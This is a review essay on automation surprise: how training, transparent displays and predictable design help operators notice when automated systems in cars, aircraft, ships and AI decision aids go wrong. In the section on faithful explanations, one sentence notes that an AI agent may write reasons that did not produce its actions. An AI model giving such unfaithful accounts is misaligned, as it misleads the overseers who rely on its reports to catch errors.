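*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that drivers' mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it had no effect. This favours teaching drivers specific facts about the system over giving them general advice to trust it less. However, drivers with better mental models may have differed in other ways too, so the result is weaker evidence for training than an experiment that assigned drivers to it would provide.

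### Being told about failures and meeting them

Researchers in Berlin compared warnings with experience in experiments on AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. The system runs by itself until a fault occurs, such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. Operators can check the diagnosis by clicking to display tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers call it complacency when operators check too little.

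Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2006, 2008) compared trainees who experienced failures of a diagnostic aid with trainees who were only told that failures could occur. In the 2006 experiment, trainees who had experienced wrong diagnoses went on to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. The participants who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. Practice with wrong diagnoses did not make trainees check more while the aid was reporting no fault, so they had not learned to suspect that it might have missed one.

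Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite kind of training, in which the aid missed faults but never misdiagnosed one. They warned all 23 engineering students included in the analysis that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told these students how many faults they had detected. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

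Eight of the ten students who had only been warned failed to notice this fault before the system reached a critical state, compared with two of the eleven who had practised. The practised group had also checked the system about a third more often while no alarm was showing. The groups were very small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

Three faults later, the aid missed another one. 22% of the warned group failed to notice it, compared with 18% of the practised group. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from a single real failure as the others had from practice. This supports practice, because trainees can experience their first failure where it does no damage.

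The training did little to help with the last fault, which the aid detected but misdiagnosed. 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include the failures of every function that operators rely on. This may be manageable for an alarm and a diagnosis, but it is much harder for a car, which can fail to see an obstacle, brake for one that is not there, misread a lane marking or hand back control without warning.

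Meeting one wrong diagnosis did help people reject another. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, warned 88 engineering students that the aid was not perfect. For half of them, it gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Overall, 4.5% of those who had already met a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. The breakdown is less encouraging:

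| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it without an earlier failure | Followed it after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses since the failure. Among those who had seen 20, the groups differed by one person. The sample is too small to show that the effect wore off, and students who had experienced a failure checked slightly more throughout the session. But most operators see far more than 20 correct results between failures.

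Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. Training that only makes people check more often would not have helped them, because they also needed to compare the readings with what the diagnosis implied.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training than these experiments. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, even in experts. Both can be right if training reduces misplaced reliance without eliminating it. In the Berlin experiments, many people still relied on the aid too much after warnings, and practice helped most against the kind of failure that people had practised.

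### Simulating rare conditions

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and Miller proposes something similar for drivers. In the planned study, one group would train in virtual reality on routine situations only. A second group would also train on extreme ones, such as ice, fog, debris and animals on the road. This group would see the car miss hazards, react to hazards that were not there, and protect them from dangers they had not noticed. The last of these could teach drivers not to overrule the car when it is right.

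About a month later, both groups would drive again, in situations they had trained on and in new but similar ones. The delay would show how much they had forgotten, and the new situations would show whether they had learned how the system behaves or just memorised examples. The paper describes a plan and reports no results.

The study would also measure mental models more directly, by asking drivers what the car would do in familiar and unfamiliar situations. It would use interviews and surveys to assess how deeply drivers understood the system. Miller accepts that people may be unable to put their whole mental model into words. A questionnaire can therefore miss knowledge that a driver uses but cannot state. It can also record knowledge that the driver does not use on the road. The earlier experiments on adaptive cruise control partly avoided this problem by measuring drivers' beliefs with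 a questionnaire and their preparedness with the side task.

### Training an organisation

An operator's knowledge may do little if the organisation's rules and habits work against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates this with two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input, while a person supervises and can halt the engagement. The Army and Navy taught their crews to use this ability very differently.

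Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, partly because ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide. Critics said training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In 2003, during the Iraq war, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an attack on a misidentified target. The operators had the authority to refuse, but they had learned from doctrine, training and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War to trust the system and act fast.

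The Navy gave people a larger role in identifying radar contacts. Several qualified sailors help to identify each one, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction.

A sceptical crew can make the opposite mistake. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships and had been warned of a possible attack, and they seem to have trusted their expectation of an attack over a correct display.

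The comparison shows that two services can supervise similar machines very differently, but not that either approach was safer. It covers a handful of incidents in different wars, without data on how often each system worked as intended. An official review of the Patriot incidents also criticised the displays and software, so doctrine and training were not the only causes. The evidence fits Dekker's view that an explanation should not stop at one person's false belief, since better-informed individuals in the Army would still have worked under rules that favoured speed.

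### Cost, software updates and untrained buyers

Good training takes time and money. The students in the Berlin experiment on missed alarms spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand before they used the aid. Airlines can pay for long courses, but even for them, training pilots on a second type of aircraft is costly and uncommon, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Miller argues that simulators are now cheap and realistic enough for car dealerships, rental agencies and driving schools to use in training drivers. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) compares virtual tours with different levels of interaction, which is relevant to how elaborate such training has to be. Repeated sessions would still add to the cost, and drivers would probably need several, because they tend to forget limits they don't encounter and practising a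 failure helps mainly with that failure.

Software updates can make good training out of date. A driver who has learned exactly when a car brakes may predict its braking wrongly after an update, and with more confidence than a driver who never learned. Manufacturers can warn drivers about the change, but drivers may not read the warning. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them an update with more prominent alerts and further checks on drivers' attention. The update came with a written summary, which drivers could ignore, but no training or certification.

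Many car buyers receive no training in driver assistance. They often get it because their new car includes it, and learn what it does as they drive. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of automated systems. An airline or a navy can enforce such standards by keeping unqualified people away from the controls. A carmaker could lock the automation until the buyer completes a tutorial, but that would not reach everyone who later borrows the car.

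## The case for showing what the system is doing

Training takes place before use, so it can only prepare an operator for what a system might do. A driver may know exactly how adaptive cruise control works and still not know whether it has detected the lorry ahead. Supporters of transparency therefore want the system to show what it is doing as it operates. They argue that operators often miss errors because a system that is still working looks the same as one about to fail.

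### Poor feedback as the cause

Norman (1989) argued that automation could do the routine work but could not handle every abnormality, and that it gave the crew too little feedback to step in when it reached its limits. He rejected the common view that accidents came from too much automation. His paper, *The "Problem" of Automation*, was written for a Royal Society meeting and appeared in the society's journal in 1990.

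In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The aircraft would normally have swung to the right, but the autopilot corrected for this, which hid the fault from the crew. When the autopilot could correct no further, the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

Another crew was luckier. The second officer of a three-engined airliner was feeding all the engines from one fuel tank when he noticed that the level in a different tank was falling. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the autopilot had been balancing the aircraft without alerting them.

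The wheel had been turning in front of the pilots all along, but it was easy to miss. Norman later took part in an informal rerun of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again overlooked the wheel, although he had read the incident report. One person's result is weak evidence, but it suggests that knowing about a failure does not make a faint sign of it easier to see.

Norman then imagines the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the aircraft became harder to hold level, the first officer would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more." The captain would be no more involved in the flying than with the autopilot, but would learn of the problem much earlier.

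This is a thought experiment, and people do not always speak up. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer warned him that they were too low and received no reply. But the captain hardly ever replied, so the first officer could not tell from his silence that anything was wrong. Norman uses the case to show that poor feedback can delay detection even without automation.

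Norman also explained why designers leave feedback out. An autopilot can fly the aircraft without it, so the designer's job appears finished once the autopilot works. A programmer could easily make an autopilot report unusual corrections, but the next fault might involve another part of the aircraft. He admitted that nobody knew how to provide such feedback in general, or how to do it without irritating pilots with unwanted comments.

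### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out what an autonomous system should show its operator. Their model borrows from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. The model has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
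- **Level 2** covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are and how uncertain the prediction is.

An operator does not always need all three. Someone who has to decide quickly may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

Chen and colleagues want transparency to help operators accept a system's correct decisions and overrule its wrong ones. They do not expect it to make people trust the system more, and if the display reveals that the system is unreliable, trust should fall.

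### A display for a ship

Suppose an operator on shore is supervising the collision-avoidance system of a cargo ship sailing north at 12 knots. A second ship, 3 nautical miles north and 3 nautical miles east of it, is heading west across its path. When two ships under engine power are crossing and risk colliding, the collision regulations require the ship that has the other on its right to give way. The operator therefore expects the cargo ship to turn right and pass behind the other, but it holds its course. The numbers and the system's rules in this example are invented.

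| Level | What the display adds | Wrong expectation it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Course north at 12 knots, no turn planned | The cargo ship is about to turn |
| 2 | The system gives way only if it predicts a gap of less than half a mile, and it predicts a larger one | The system gives way to every ship crossing from the right |
| 3 | Predicted gap of 0.6 miles in 17 minutes, but anything from zero to 1.3 miles is possible | The ships are certain to pass safely |

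The first level stops the operator from waiting for a turn that is not coming, but does not show whether holding course is a mistake. The second shows which rule the system is following, and could also show that the system is correct. For example, if the water to the right were too shallow, the system might have planned to slow down instead.

The third level shows how thin the margin is. If the other ship is moving at *v* knots and neither ship changes course or speed, the smallest distance between them, in nautical miles, is

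*gap = 3 × |12 − v| / √(v² + 144)*

The system estimates the other ship's speed at 9 knots, which gives a gap of 0.6 miles. At 9.5 knots the gap is already below the half-mile limit, and at 12 knots the ships collide after 15 minutes. If the estimate could be wrong by 3 knots either way, a display that shows only the 0.6-mile gap hides the risk of a collision.

Chen and colleagues found that research on how to display uncertainty is inconsistent, but they suggest using ranges or graphics because people often misread probabilities. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. The ship's display could shade the area on the chart where the other ship might be in 15 minutes.

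Operators on shore depend on such displays more than a crew on board does, because they cannot feel the ship move or look out of its windows. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, examined 100 studies of autonomous ships. They distinguish operators who steer a ship remotely from those who supervise it and intervene only when necessary. Some supervisors follow the navigation and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others stand by until the system asks for help.

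All of them need to know what the system is doing now and what it will do next. The review finds that unsafe actions by operators cluster around handovers and emergencies. An operator on standby may have to take over without having followed the events that led to the request. That operator may need the first level of the display most urgently, and then the reason for the request. Zhang and colleagues also recommend showing which collision rule the system is applying, and propose adjusting the amount of explanation to the operator's mental workload.

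### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

Transparency can mean that an operator sees into a system because its display shows how it works, such as the rule it is applying or the data it is using. It can also mean that the operator sees clearly through the system to the task and the world it acts on, as through a window.

During the fuel leak, the gauges showed the crew the state of the aircraft and prompted them to investigate. The turned wheel showed them how much the autopilot was compensating, which revealed the problem it had been masking.

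Suppose the ship's radar misses a small fishing boat. A list of tracked vessels would look normal without it. A camera picture would show the boat, but the operator might assume that the system had detected it too. If the display marks every tracked vessel on the camera picture, the boat will be the only one without a mark, and the operator can see that the system is not tracking it.

The three levels of the ship display mostly show the operator what the system is doing. The display's predictions concern the outside world but carry over any mistake in the system's sensing. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a model by Lyons that covers both how a robot reaches its decisions and how it senses its surroundings. In one of Lyons's examples, a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from sensors on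 the ground. People who know this can tell that its findings are suspect if someone has tampered with the ground sensors.

### When to explain and what to show

An explanation given before use lets the operator study the system's general rules and ask questions. But it cannot include details that arise during operation, such as another ship's current speed, and the operator may have forgotten it by the time it matters, as drivers forgot system limits they never encountered.

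An explanation shown during operation applies to the situation at hand and can stay correct after a software update. If the manufacturer raises the ship's half-mile limit to a mile, a display that reads the limit from the running software will show the new limit.

The drawback of showing an explanation is that the operator must read it while doing the job. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) found that written reasons for flagging a suspicious ship had little effect, and they note that such text can compete with the task for attention. A short display therefore works best for someone who already knows how the system uses a figure such as "predicted gap 0.6 miles".

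Designers must also choose between raw data, reasons and confidence estimates. Raw data, such as a camera picture, can expose a mistake in the system's view of the world, but the operator has to interpret it. Reasons save that work and let the operator use knowledge the system lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives the example of a system that plans around three constraints. An operator who sees them may know from an intelligence report that one no longer matters, and tell the system to ignore it. Without seeing the constraints, the operator might never realise a better plan existed.

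A confidence estimate helps the operator decide when to check, but does not reveal what is wrong. It can also mislead, because a system that has missed the fishing boat may report high confidence that the way is clear. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Rovira and others in which colours showed how reliable each source of information was. When the work was demanding, performance fell less for people with these colours than for people using the same decision aid without them. Separate ratings can also direct the operator to the source that needs checking, which a single overall score cannot do.

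An alarm gives the operator even less information than a confidence estimate. For the 747's crew, an alarm that sounded only when the autopilot reached its limit would have come too late. A continuous display of how much the autopilot was correcting could have shown them the problem as it developed.

### An experiment with unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested whether more transparency improves people's decisions. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a planning system recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block.

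At the lowest level, participants saw only the plans. The next level added the system's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The highest level also showed uncertainty, using transparent symbols and notes, such as a note that fog might affect speed in an unknown way.

In three of the eight missions in each block, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions. Participants therefore had to compare each recommendation with what they knew about the mission, as an operator must when a system has overlooked something.

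Performance improved with transparency, without longer response times or a higher workload. Bhaskara gives figures for how often participants accepted a correct recommendation:

| What participants saw | Correct recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| Plans only | About 76% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% |

Most of the gain came from the reasons. Uncertainty added two more points, but that difference was not reliable. These figures alone do not show that people became better at catching errors, because someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100%. Participants' overall performance also improved on a measure that included whether they rejected wrong recommendations, which is stronger evidence.

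The experiment is good evidence that reasons can help people judge a plan that is waiting for approval. It is weaker evidence about how quickly an operator would notice an error in a system that is already acting. Participants also had more reason to check the planning system, which was often wrong, than an operator has to check a system that has not yet failed.

Another experiment measured expectations more directly. In the 2018 paper on transparency and teamwork, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. They were better at predicting what would happen to the robot when its display included its own predictions than when it showed only its actions, or only its actions and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Better predictions should help an operator notice when a system departs from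 its plan, although this experiment did not test that. Results elsewhere vary, and Bhaskara's review includes experiments in which extra information made performance worse.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the decision. It can be worded identically to a merely plausible explanation, which gives a reason that sounds right whether or not the system used it.

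Suppose the ship's display reads "Holding course: crossing ship will pass well clear". If the software produces this message from the predicted gap, the message will change when the gap becomes too small or the radar loses the other ship. But a programmer could have attached the message to the command to hold course. It would then appear whenever the ship held its course near another vessel, even if the system had made no prediction.

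The attached message, like the cue in the last row of the earlier table of odds, cannot reveal a failure. It may even delay detection by giving the operator a reason to stop looking. An operator might still catch an error if the message happened to clash with the camera picture. The same problem arises when an AI agent writes reasons that did not produce its actions.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) built a display that showed a decision aid's calculations. The aid compared two unmanned vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. It sometimes ignored a relevant hazard, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculated its effect. For example, it might add only 10 minutes to the travel time for a storm that added 14.

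One version of the display showed only the aid's final score for each quality. The more detailed version also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Participants could compare these figures with the correct ones on a map, so they could spot an omission from a missing hazard symbol or a miscalculation from a 10 in place of a 14. A sentence saying that the storm would slow the vehicle down would not have exposed the miscalculation, because it would have been plausible with either number.

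The detailed display made decisions faster and more accurate, but people using it still accepted more wrong advice when the aid was 90% reliable than when it was 65% reliable. A faithful explanation makes an error visible, but the operator still has to check the explanation against something else.

Developers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the system's input and checking whether the explanation changes. In a simulator, they could remove the crossing ship from the radar data. If the display still shows the ship passing well clear, its explanation cannot alert an operator to a radar failure.

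## The case for making the system behave as people expect

Training and displays change what the operator knows, while a third remedy changes how the system behaves. Supporters of this remedy argue that if competent people keep mispredicting a system, its behaviour is defective, even when it does exactly what its designers specified. In Sarter and Woods's simulator experiment, only 3 of 20 airline pilots knew every way to leave the automatic approach mode. With 17 pilots missing at least one way, the problem seems to be the mode's design rather than any one pilot's training.

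A better design also reaches every operator at once, including someone who borrows the car and never reads the manual, and operators don't have to remember it. It should make real errors easier to notice too. Suppose a working system surprises its operator on one trip in ten, and a failed system does so on every trip. A surprise is then ten times as likely with a failed system as with a working one. If designers cut the harmless surprises to one trip in a hundred, it becomes a hundred times as likely. For an operator who initially puts the chance of a failure at 1 in 1,000, one surprise raises it to about 1% with the first design and 9% with the second.

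### How an MD-88 pilot cancelled the level-off

The MD-88 case that Rushby analysed comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew had abandoned a landing and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control told them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen altitude. The captain then set the autopilot to climb at about 2,000 feet per minute.

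As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched to a mode that climbs at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off, so the autopilot switched automatically to capture mode, which flies a smooth curve onto the new altitude. Entering this mode also disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot into vertical speed mode. In that mode the aircraft keeps climbing unless the capture function is armed.

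The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500 feet with a warning sounding. The capture function had in fact armed, but the captain's own adjustment had cancelled the level-off. If the captain had turned the wheel a moment earlier, the aircraft would have climbed faster and then levelled off as planned.

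The only sign that the level-off had become so easy to cancel was that a small window on the display went blank. Training could have taught the captain to leave the wheel alone near the chosen altitude, but nobody can read a display and react to it in a tenth of a second.

### Comparing the autopilot with the pilot's mental model

Rushby wrote both the autopilot and a plausible mental model of it as state machines. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The autopilot's state consists of its climb mode and whether capture is armed. The pilot's mental model is simpler, and its state consists only of whether the aircraft will level off at the chosen altitude.

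| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if it was armed | Starts or stops expecting a level-off |
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Enters that mode | None |
| Aircraft comes near the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, enters capture mode and disarms capture | None |
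| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If capture is armed or capture mode is on, holds the altitude with capture disarmed | The level-off is complete |

The mental model leaves out capture mode. That is not a mistake in itself, because a pilot doesn't need to know how the autopilot levels off as long as it does. The two machines agree if the pilot expects a level-off exactly when capture is armed or capture mode is on.

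A model checker is a program that tests such a condition exhaustively. It starts from an initial state, applies every possible event, and does the same from each new state it reaches. With a finite number of states, the search must end. If the condition fails anywhere, the program prints the events that led there. For the MD-88, Rushby's program needed 0.24 seconds and three events:

| Event | Climb mode | Capture armed | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
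|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

This is essentially what happened in the simulator. Test pilots might have found it too, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences, and here the outcome depended on the order of two events a tenth of a second apart.

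### Repairs that created new surprises

Leveson and Palmer, who had analysed the same incident by hand, proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding its altitude. Rushby put this change into the model and ran the program again. It found another divergence, so he made a further change, and then one more:

| Design | Divergence the program found |
|---|---|
| Original | Adjusting the vertical speed during the level-off cancels it |
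| Capture stays armed until the autopilot enters altitude hold | Selecting altitude hold on the way up disarms capture, but the pilot still thinks it is armed |
| Altitude hold no longer disarms capture | Pressing the capture button during the level-off disarms capture, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
| The capture button has no effect during the level-off | None |

Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but they had not reported the problem with altitude hold. Each run took about a quarter of a second, so a designer could try dozens of alternatives in an afternoon.

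The last repair is less complete than the table suggests. The program found no divergence because the mental model had changed along with the autopilot, and now describes a pilot who knows that the disabled button does nothing at that point. A pilot who presses it and assumes that the level-off is cancelled would still be wrong, so pilots would have to learn in training that the button has no effect then.

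The method can find only divergences from the mental model the analyst supplies. Suppose a pilot believes that every change of climb mode disarms capture, so presses the button again each time. On the repaired autopilot, that second press would disarm capture. The program would miss this surprise unless an analyst had thought of the belief and written it down. Rushby suggests taking mental models from training materials or human factors specialists, and testing a model learned on one aircraft against the autopilot of another. He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that randomly flips the pilot's expectation. A light showing whether capture is armed prevented wrong predictions about the effects of the pilot's own actions, provided the pilot checked the light before each action.

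The method also leaves out attention and workload, and Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real MD-88 autopilot. No pilots flew the repaired version. The analysis therefore shows that designers can find and remove a mismatch on paper, but it does not measure how much sooner crews would then notice errors.

### A robot that takes the long way round

Sometimes the best action is one the operator would not expect. Suppose a robot carries supplies through a building while a supervisor watches its position on a map. The usual corridor takes 8 steps, but boxes are blocking it, so the robot takes a 12-step route. The supervisor doesn't know about the boxes and may think the robot is lost.

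Researchers in robot planning have developed two responses. In the first, called explicable planning, the robot prefers a plan that the person would expect. If pushing the boxes aside takes as long as moving 6 steps, the expected route through the corridor takes the equivalent of 14 steps, 2 more than the long way. The planner can add a penalty to any route the supervisor would not expect, and it will choose the corridor if the penalty is more than 2 steps. The supervisor then sees the robot pause on the expected route, which may need no explanation. But if a locked door, rather than boxes, blocks the corridor, the robot cannot follow the expected plan.

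The second response, model reconciliation, leaves the robot on its best route and corrects the supervisor's mental model. The planner searches for the smallest correction that makes the robot's route look best to the supervisor. Here, a single message saying that the corridor is blocked is enough.

Telling the supervisor only about the corridor would not be enough if the supervisor also knew of a 10-step route through a loading bay, because the supervisor would then expect the robot to take that route. If the loading bay is locked, the planner has to report that too. The planner can work out what to include by correcting a copy of the supervisor's map, first one fact at a time and then two together, until the 12-step route is the shortest on it. It can leave out the robot's other information about the building.

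A correction also gives the supervisor something to check. If a camera shows that the corridor is clear, the supervisor has found a sensor fault that the 12-step route alone would not have revealed. Expected behaviour has the advantage that no one has to read a message. Both responses share a weakness with model checking, which is that the planner needs an accurate description of what the person believes.

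### Updates that break what users have learned

An update can suddenly make a system unpredictable to people who have used it for months. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, which covers AI systems that recommend a decision for a person to accept or reject. Users gradually learn which recommendations they can trust. An update may improve the system on average but introduce errors in cases that users had stopped checking.

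Suppose an old model gets 80 of 100 cases right. Its replacement gets 88 right, including only 72 of the 80 that the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of an update as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right, which here is 72/80, or 90%. The new model makes 12 errors, and 8 of them are in cases where users had learned to rely on the system.

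The payments in their experiment show what this could cost. Participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Applied to the example, a user who knew exactly where the old model failed would earn:

| Situation | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Old model | 80 × $0.04 = $3.20 |
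| New model, user still trusts the original 80 cases | 72 × $0.04 − 8 × $0.16 = $1.60 |
| New model, user has learned its errors | 88 × $0.04 = $3.52 |

The better model halves this user's earnings until the user has learned where it fails. After that, it earns the user 32 cents more per 100 cases than the old one did, so the user needs another 500 cases to recover the money lost in every 100 cases of misplaced trust. If the next update arrives before then, the user never catches up. A smaller update that got 84 cases right, including all of the original 80, would not reduce the user's earnings at any point.

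In the experiment, online workers judged whether objects were defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. The objects' true labels were random, so participants could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new errors, participants did worse than they would have with the old version, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong. When it introduced none, they did better. The scores measure how much wrong expectations hurt performance, but not how long participants took to notice an error. Participants also saw the result of every decision immediately. Many operators do not, so they may take longer to learn how an updated system behaves.

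Bansal and colleagues also trained models to predict deaths in hospital, repeat offending and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version performed better in every case, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. Commercial updates may be less drastic than a 25-fold increase in training data. To improve compatibility, the researchers added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

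*total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old model got right*

With λ = 2, an error the old model did not make counts three times as much as one it did make. Increasing λ at first made the new models more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point accuracy fell noticeably. Because users trust the model in different cases, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later fitted the penalty for new errors to each user.

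Recent papers on language models usually call such new errors negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. In five updates within the same model family, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming problems, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old versions had solved. In a multiple-choice test, one model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal before its update but named the howler monkey afterward.

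Sheng and Lu found that the old model's confidence predicted fairly well where new errors would appear on multiple-choice questions, but on programming problems it was often little better than chance. Sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model did not reliably help, because the old model also gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. Only one of the three cases they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The study shows that new errors occur even when average performance improves, but it had no human users, so it does not measure how often people miss those errors.

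The same can happen when developers replace only part of a system. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures which queries get worse results after the search component changes. Preventing new errors can have drawbacks, though. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that one way to protect a model's accuracy on existing categories may reduce its accuracy on newly added ones. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), the update can only add refusals, so it may withhold a correct answer but cannot replace it with a wrong one. A user is much more likely to notice a refusal than a plausible error.

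### Looking for mismatches before the system is in use

Designers can look for likely mismatches without writing a state machine. In *Safety Assessment 2030*, Meyer, Bjursten Carlsson and colleagues (2024) developed a guideline for the Swedish air traffic control provider LFV. They had reviewed 17 safety assessment methods and found that 15 offered no explicit help in identifying automation surprise.

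Their guideline treats the gap between expectation and behaviour as the hazard. The surprise itself is useful, because the operator can then start to correct the gap. Assessors work with experienced operators through four steps, illustrated here by an Asiana Airlines crash in San Francisco in 2013, in which the automatic throttle had switched off without the crew realising:

1. List the functions of the automation. One of them is the automatic throttle.
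2. List the information from each function that operators use for safety-critical decisions, such as whether the throttle is active.
3. Ask how that information could mislead them. It might be too late, too small or too similar to something else. Here, the indication might be too small.
4. Describe the resulting hazard: the pilots believe that the throttle is controlling their speed when it is not.

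Even a simple display can create such a hazard. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in 2014, the airline's tracking system was only projecting the aircraft's position, but this made it appear to be still flying. The airline told controllers that the positions were unreliable more than two hours after the transponder signal was lost.

Meyer and colleagues tested the guideline in workshops on three air traffic control systems. It worked well for an AI assistant that recommends how to keep aircraft apart and for a digital assistant that can issue clearances to arriving aircraft. It worked badly for a system that lets one controller run two airports by video. The controllers who assessed that system struggled to say what counted as automation or what they expected from it. The researchers suspect that the controllers had used most of the equipment for so long that they no longer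 noticed their expectations. If so, the method works least well on the expectations that operators are least likely to question. The workshops tested only whether people could use the guideline, not whether the hazards participants listed went on to occur or whether another method would have found them too.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose analysing risks earlier, while designers are still deciding how the system will work. Analysts draw the human's and the machine's decisions as two parallel loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point they ask a fixed set of questions, such as whether a small change in input could cause a large change in output, and whether the system copes with situations at the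 edge of what it was designed for. They then tailor the list of possible failures to the application and trace the causes and effects of those failures through the diagram.

Larwood and colleagues give an invented example in which an AI system recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or is hard to understand, the controller may start to ignore it or may accept it without understanding it. As a result, a correct recommendation could go unused or a wrong one could cause harm. The method requires designers to consider these reactions before they build anything, but Larwood and colleagues do not report a trial on a real system.

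### What predictability costs

A system can avoid constantly changing its recommendation by requiring a larger change in the evidence before it switches. Suppose a light turns green when a reading is above 50% and red when it is below. Near 50%, the light will flicker. If it turns green only above 55% and red only below 45%, the flickering stops, but the light reacts later and may still be green after the reading has fallen to 46%.

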